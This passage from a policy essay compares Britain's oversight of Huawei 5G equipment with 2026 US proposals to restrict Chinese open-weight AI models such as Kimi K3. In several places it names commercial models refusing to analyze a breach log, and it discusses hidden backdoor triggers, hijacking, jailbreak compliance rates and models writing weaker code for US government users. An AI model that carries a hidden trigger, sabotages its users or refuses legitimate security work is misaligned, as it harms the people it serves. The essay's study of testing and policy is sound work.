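In its analysis of the sanctions, the NCSC saw two realistic ways for Huawei to keep supplying Britain. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' general-purpose chips, but the NCSC did not trust it to do this safely given its record on software. Or it could develop chips without American technology, a "truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. Either way, the engineers in Banbury would have to examine unfamiliar products, and in the second case also the new tools used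 to build them. The NCSC thought it might never gain enough confidence in them.

The sanctions also meant that Huawei might not be allowed to send the Banbury center the products and designs it needed, because the center belonged to Huawei's British company, which was on an American trade blacklist. The NCSC was trying to move the center into a separate company.

The stated cause was therefore a loss of oversight. The NCSC did not report new sabotage or adopt Australia's view of the core and the edge. The British scheme had depended on Huawei's cooperation and on products that changed slowly enough for engineers to follow, and another government's trade policy undermined both.

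The new advice still distinguished between uses. Operators could keep existing Huawei equipment and install remaining stock from before the sanctions. In fiber broadband, excluding Huawei would have left Nokia as the only large supplier of access equipment. The NCSC judged relying on one large supplier even riskier than keeping Huawei, so it planned to allow new Huawei equipment in fiber broadband for a short transition.

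The NCSC also rejected a quick removal of everything Huawei had supplied. Replacing so much equipment at once would have been "perilous" and would have left operators little time to deal with other attacks. In January it had expected operators to reduce their use of Huawei to the recommended levels within three years, by about the start of 2023. After the reversal, the government set a 2027 deadline for removing Huawei from 5G networks completely, according to its *5G Diversification Strategy*.

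### What is different about a downloaded model

The older products depend on their suppliers in ways that a downloaded model does not.

| Question | Antivirus software | 5G equipment | Downloaded AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier change it after installation? | Yes, even daily | Yes, through updates and support | No, unless the user installs a new version |
| What happens if updates stop? | It soon misses new threats | Faults and security holes remain | It works as before but falls behind newer models |
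| Who decides what it can reach? | Mostly the supplier | The operator, within the limits of the network's design | The user |
| Can a later ban disable it? | Largely, by stopping updates | No, operators have to replace it | No |

Antivirus software is nearly useless unless its signatures are updated, so its users have to keep trusting the maker. Users of a model that summarizes letters well today can keep using the same file and get equally good summaries in five years. If relations with China broke down, nobody in Beijing could order a change to a copy on an isolated machine in London. This is the main reason not to extend a Kaspersky-style ban to offline models, since much of the American case against Kaspersky rested on what Russia could make the company do later.

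Freezing the weights also preserves any sabotage already in them. In a crisis, someone who knew a trigger would have more reason to use it, so t could rise even though the file had not changed. Offices also replace their models eventually. One that installs the developer's latest release twice a year has a slow version of the update channel again, although it can choose when to install each release and test it first. A hosted model is much closer to antivirus software because the developer can change it overnight.

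Approvals for AI models could follow the British distinction between old and redesigned Huawei equipment. An approval could apply to one particular set of weights and lapse when the office installs another, even from the same developer. CAISI's hijacking tests showed that the result for one Chinese model is a poor guide to the result for another.

The easiest safeguards for AI, such as a ministry disconnecting a computer or refusing an agent a password, also need no help from a supplier such as Moonshot. To examine Huawei's products properly, Britain needed Huawei to send designs to the evaluation centre in Banbury.

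The timing of a ban matters more for open-weight models than for conventional software. Just Security points out that a ban cannot recall weights users have already downloaded. The Commerce Department could take three years over Kaspersky and still make its installed software gradually less effective by cutting off updates. A similar ban on an open-weight model would leave every downloaded copy working, and officials would have to find the copies one by one.

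The AI rules in earlier sections include nothing like Britain's 35% cap. A cap would limit how much could fail at once, though it would not make any single use safer. In the first section's example, 10,000 offices using the same summarizer can expect to lose a total of $20 million if the model is flawed. If no more than 35% of them could use any one base model, that figure would fall to $7 million. The same limit would be worth having for American models.

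### When a text tool becomes an agent

Sensitive functions in a 5G network move toward the edge over years, and engineers plan each move. An AI model can go from a very safe use to a dangerous one in a minute, as when the approved summarizer later gets an email account. An administrator may only have to turn on a setting in the software around the model so that it can look up file numbers or send messages. The model's weights don't change, and the staff still call the program "the summarizer."

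The risk can rise even when the settings stay the same. Clerks who checked every summary in January may check one in ten by June. An office that first used the model on planning letters may later use it on bids for a port contract. The developer's government may also become more hostile, as Russia's did in 2022.

A few such changes can add more risk than all the other programs pose together. Suppose an agency approves 1,000 summarizers, and staff later turn ten of them into agents with access to valuable systems. Using the invented figures from the first section, the ten agents have a combined expected loss of $500,000, compared with about $20,000 for the other 990 programs. An agency that graded each program only once, before deployment, would miss nearly all of the risk.

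The NCSC's question about what a product is *capable* of collecting suggests a stricter way to grade. An official would rate the summarizer by the most access anyone could give it from its settings page, even if it has less access today. Taken literally, this would put many ordinary chat programs in the same tier as agents. It becomes practical when something outside the program limits its access. A program on a machine with no network connection cannot send email, whatever its settings. On a connected server, a separate team could control the firewall and issue all passwords, so the administrator's changes to the settings would have little effect until that team agreed.

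Each request for a new password then gives the team a reason to recheck the program's tier. But clerks could stop reading the letters, or the letters could change subject, without anyone having to make a request, so approvals should also expire, perhaps after a year.

Whether tiers can work for a system therefore depends on who can move it from one tier to another. Connecting an isolated computer takes new hardware or a cable, which someone will probably notice. On a shared platform where any employee can connect a model to email and files, the distinction between text tool and agent may collapse, as Burgess saw happening to the one between core and edge in 5G. A ministry that cannot control those connections would do better to follow Australia and keep distrusted models off the whole platform.

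## Proposals after the release of Kimi K3

In July 2026 officials in Washington considered whether American companies in general should be able to use Chinese models, a much larger question than whether a ministry should keep distrusted models off its own platform. They were responding to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on July 16. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. Moonshot published the weights on July 27 and said this would lower barriers and give users more privacy, as Caixin Global (2026) reported.

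### The options in Washington

Parts of the Trump administration had wanted to restrict Chinese models since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four measures that officials had considered:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish an advisory about the risks.
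- The president could order that American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could write rules against Chinese open-weight models under its powers to protect technology supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four, but the release of Kimi K3 revived the effort. One source told Axios that procurement rules, blacklist threats and public pressure were already working, more slowly than a ban would but more durably.

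The Entity List is an odd tool for this purpose, because it restricts what Americans export to a company, not what they download from it. Z.ai was already on the list under its old name, Zhipu, when Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at Hugging Face. Listing Moonshot might still deter large cloud providers, because they need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. The model's license requires this of any company that runs models for customers and has more than $20 million in annual revenue.

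Liability for hosts is more interesting because its effect would vary with the use. With the invented figures from the first section, a host would expect to pay $20 for a breach through the summarizer and $50,000 for one through the agent, so it would have reason to charge more for the agent or turn that customer away. But no host can honestly guarantee that a model has no backdoor, so if officials strictly enforced that guarantee, the order would effectively ban hosting. The order would not affect a company that ran the same agent on its own servers.

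On July 29 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to the commerce secretary and proposed extending the Pentagon's DeepSeek ban to more Chinese models and barring contractors across the government from using them (Cotton, 2026). He said that large defense contractors were using Cursor's Kimi-based tools to build Pentagon software, and that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the user is American. He cites Booz Allen for the second claim, but Booz Allen found this only when the user seemed to work for the US government.

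### What the joint assessment tested

The British and American AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after the model's release. The assessment covered only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Besides the simulated corporate network, the institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent security holes in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets a higher score the closer it comes to a working attack.

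Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, whereas the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not show how much help a criminal could get from their public versions.

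The institutes ran only a few tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They did not look for backdoors, political slant or insecure code.

The Kimi K3 results therefore provide almost no evidence about p, the probability of sabotage, but they are a reason to raise the estimate of D for an agent connected to a network. They also went out of date quickly. In September, NIST identified a newer Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

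### Copying and competition

Much of the official anger at Moonshot was about copying. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the company had trained Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5 and had used Nvidia chips it was not allowed to have. Moonshot denied copying other models, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to matter. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the administration as supporting open-weight models while accusing Chinese companies of theft.

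Even if Kratsios is right about the copying, that is no reason for a rule against copying to treat uses differently, since an offline summarizer and a power grid agent would run the same copied model. If Moonshot paid Anthropic for a license, that would end the complaint about copying without changing the risk of sabotage.

Every side also has commercial interests. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected the government to blacklist Chinese companies "to protect investment in American frontier AI models." David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A government may decide to protect its companies from cheap or copied products, but it can do so through tariffs and trade cases without making a claim about sabotage.

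### Two letters from industry and Anthropic's reply

In a July 22 letter on behalf of nearly 200 startups, the newly formed Little Tech Association asked President Trump for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. In The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*, the association's director asks for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer," and one member predicts that a ban would immediately put hundreds of companies out of business.

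Larger companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published their own letter on July 24. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), which may be why the letter is sometimes dated July 27.

An August 3 article in Just Security quotes the industry's call for "proportionate safeguards" as if it came from the letter that Google and OpenAI joined, but the phrase does not appear in that letter. The startups probably wrote it, because Homeland Security Today's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* attributes the words just before the phrase to them.

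Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the big companies' letter, does not mention China. The signatories, who include CrowdStrike, concede that modified models are hard to trace and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms." That standard is reasonable for a summarizer, where the first failure would probably do little damage, but poor for an agent that controls a power grid, because a well-hidden backdoor may do no harm until someone uses it.

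Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign, published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on July 27. Amodei opposes banning open-weight models and names two dangers that a ban would not address. An authoritarian government could build models more powerful than America's and use them for war or repression, whether or not American businesses used them. Criminals could use a capable model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they would ignore a rule for legitimate companies.

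Amodei proposes tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks, and alignment risks, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The August 3 article suggests that action on distillation could end up excluding Chinese models from the American market, though Amodei does not ask for that.

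These measures mostly concern how powerful a model is, and neither of the dangers Amodei describes is a developer sabotaging its own customers. A small model below the threshold would not need testing even if a company gave it the passwords to a water plant. Chip controls could slow development of the next Chinese model but would not make the current one safer to use.

### Tests as a condition of use

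The August 3 article in Just Security proposes making the testing Amodei suggested a condition of access to the American market. Any model, Chinese or American, could enter if it passed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Testing would continue afterward, and a model could lose its approval if a new flaw appeared. Complaints about copying would go to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American intellectual property.

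China could hardly object in principle, since it already screens every public AI model, foreign or domestic, for political content. Treating all countries alike would make the tests harder to use as disguised protectionism. But a model's result would apply to every use. If Kimi K3 failed because it could help criminals attack networks, an archivist could not use it to summarize old letters. If it passed, a utility could give it control of a dam, even though none of the three tests would check for a hidden trigger.

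Four months before the release of Kimi K3, *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) proposed tests for models on American infrastructure. Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, considers a general ban unenforceable because dozens of sites offer copies of the models. A broad ban could also cover thousands of derivative models from developers with no connection to China's security services.

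The essay proposes different measures for different problems. Model libraries such as Hugging Face would have to document where models came from and scan them for known signs of poisoning. AI services would have to disclose where they process data. Federal contractors and anyone who handles controlled government information could not use models running on servers located in an adversary country or accessible to one. Models on American cloud platforms would have to reach minimum scores on standard safety tests.

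Fedasiuk suggests testing how easily models can be jailbroken, or tricked into helping with something harmful. When CAISI used common jailbreaking techniques, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Such tests are a good measure of how useful a model is to criminals, but they don't measure whether it would act against an honest user, so a sabotaged model could pass easily. Very strict refusals can also block legitimate work, as when commercial models refused to analyze Hugging Face's attack log.

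The contractor rule is stricter for more sensitive data, but it depends on where a model runs, not on what it can do. A contractor could still run a Kimi agent with administrator credentials on its own machines, as the Czech exemption for local models also allows. Fedasiuk acknowledges that no certification can rule out a backdoor.

### Test, set standards, then restrict

Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the most detailed plan in Just Security on August 17. His *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), published in June, had described the national security risks of China's advanced AI. The August article proposes to deal with those risks in stages.

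The government would start by testing Chinese models quickly and publishing the results. Remler says CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. He estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year, and wants close allies to take part so that any restrictions would look less like American protectionism.

NIST would then work with American developers to turn the tests into standards. It cannot make the standards binding, but cloud providers and large buyers could adopt them voluntarily, and government contracts could require them later. NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information at defense contractors developed in a similar way. Remler mainly wants to reach cloud providers, coding platforms and business software companies, because each company's decision affects many users.

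Remler would test for jailbreaking, hijacking, backdoors and political slant, and says all four can be measured. This is too optimistic about backdoors, because testers cannot count triggers that nobody has found. He also writes that no Chinese model would come close to passing, but in CAISI's July tests none of the publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

Restrictions would come last. Remler says the Commerce Department could use its ICTS authority over foreign information technology to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese servers. He offers two templates for such a rule.

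Under the company template, which follows the Kaspersky ban, the department would name a developer, such as Moonshot, because of its ties to Chinese security services. The rule would be easy to understand, but it would cover every hosted use of that developer's models, and customers could move to another Chinese developer the next day. The reasoning also fits downloaded weights less well than it fits antivirus software.

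The technology template follows a January 2025 rule on connected vehicles. The department defined a category of technology and banned it if the company that designed, developed or supplied it was under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The category covers systems that let a car communicate with the outside world and software that lets it drive itself, but not parts such as seats or brake pads. The communication systems correspond fairly closely to access, and the driving software to autonomy.

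Remler writes that test results could determine which models, developers and uses such a rule would cover. Because it could name uses, this is the better template for a tiered rule. For example, the department could ban models from Chinese developers, and models derived from their weights, in any system that can change power grid settings or administer a cloud network, but still allow them in offline summarizers. Test results can help officials choose the models, but they would have to choose the uses by looking at what each system can reach.

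The table compares the proposals for two uses of Kimi K3. It assumes that the summarizer runs on the user's own computer and that an American cloud company hosts the agent.

| Proposal | Offline summarizer | Agent with administrator credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for hosts | Unaffected | Allowed if the host accepts liability |
| Common safety tests | Allowed if Kimi K3 passes | Allowed if Kimi K3 passes |
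| Fedasiuk's cloud standards | Unaffected | Allowed if Kimi K3 passes |
| Cotton's contractor ban | Banned for contractors | Banned for contractors |
| Company template, naming Moonshot | Probably unaffected once downloaded | Banned |
| Technology template, limited to risky uses | Allowed | Banned |

A use-based rule would be hard to enforce through cloud companies alone. A host that offers Kimi K3 through an API sees the prompts and answers, but not what the customer's software does with the answers. It could ask customers to declare their uses, but some would get them wrong or lie. The rule would work better if it also bound the operators of the power grid or cloud network, as Lithuania's law binds solar park operators.

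### When commercial code reaches a defense contractor

Remler makes an objection to tiers that also applies to his own technology template. The line between ordinary and critical uses is unstable, because code that a model writes for a startup may later belong to a defense contractor. Suppose a startup uses a Kimi agent to write scheduling software for dentists, and three years later a contractor buys the company and uses the software to schedule aircraft repairs. A flaw in the software could then become very useful to a foreign government, even though no rule applied when the agent wrote the code.

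The objection is strong for code but much weaker for most other uses. Once a company removes an agent that manages its cloud account and changes the passwords, the agent is no longer a danger through that account. A summary of an old letter seldom becomes part of a weapons system. The objection is therefore a reason to treat code as a special case, but not to ban the archivist's summarizer.

One reply is to check the code when it enters the more sensitive system. Contractors already use software from strangers, including open-source libraries, and should not trust such software just because it was safe enough for earlier customers such as dentists. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 startups use a Kimi agent and 20 of them later sell software to defense contractors. If a trusted model would cost each startup an extra $20,000, a ban would cost $20 million in total. If a careful review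 of one startup's code costs $150,000, reviewing all 20 would cost $3 million. The ban would be cheaper only if more than 133 of the startups sold to contractors.

That comparison overstates how well the review works, because reviewers miss subtle flaws. A contractor may need to rewrite the parts that handle logins and permissions, or refuse the software for its most sensitive systems. Knowing which parts a model wrote would help. Coding tools could easily record the base model with each change, but reconstructing that information three years later may be impossible. Remler considers labels for services that use Chinese models meaningless without public test results, but even a bare record would show a contractor which code to check.

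Neither reply works well for a small open-source library that thousands of products use. Its volunteer maintainer may never deal with a contractor, and the library can enter a military system as part of five other products without anyone deciding to allow it. Reviewing the library once, at public expense, makes more sense than expecting each contractor to find it. A ban on Chinese models would bind American maintainers at most, and many libraries also have contributors in other countries.

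Cotton's example is easier to handle, because a defense contractor that uses a Kimi-based tool to write Pentagon software is already in the critical tier. A rule for contractors could cover that use without restricting the dentists' startup.

### What had been adopted by December 2026

The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that administration officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers. They set aside these options, the broadest under discussion, for the time being after Silicon Valley objected. A White House official said that nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban. At one point the White House favored bans on specific models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

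In August the White House completed a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework states that it does not restrict open models after their release. It left the question of Chinese models unresolved. The security agencies' September advisory came closest to the one officials had considered in 2025, but its main accusation was copying.

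The government did tighten controls on chips. On November 15, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers need a license to use such chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule may slow the development of Moonshot's next model, but it does not restrict what Americans do with Kimi K3.

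The next day, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models. They warn that companies can rename an adapted model and build it into other products, and that replacing such models can take months. Their nonbinding recommendations include better knowledge of which models are running and an American alternative to the Chinese ones.

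Congress could still act through the annual defense bill, which it used for the DeepSeek ban. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the bill for fiscal year 2027 had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October. Congress was still working on it in early December. In the meantime, none of these measures prevented a private American company from downloading Kimi K3 and giving it administrator access to the company's own network.
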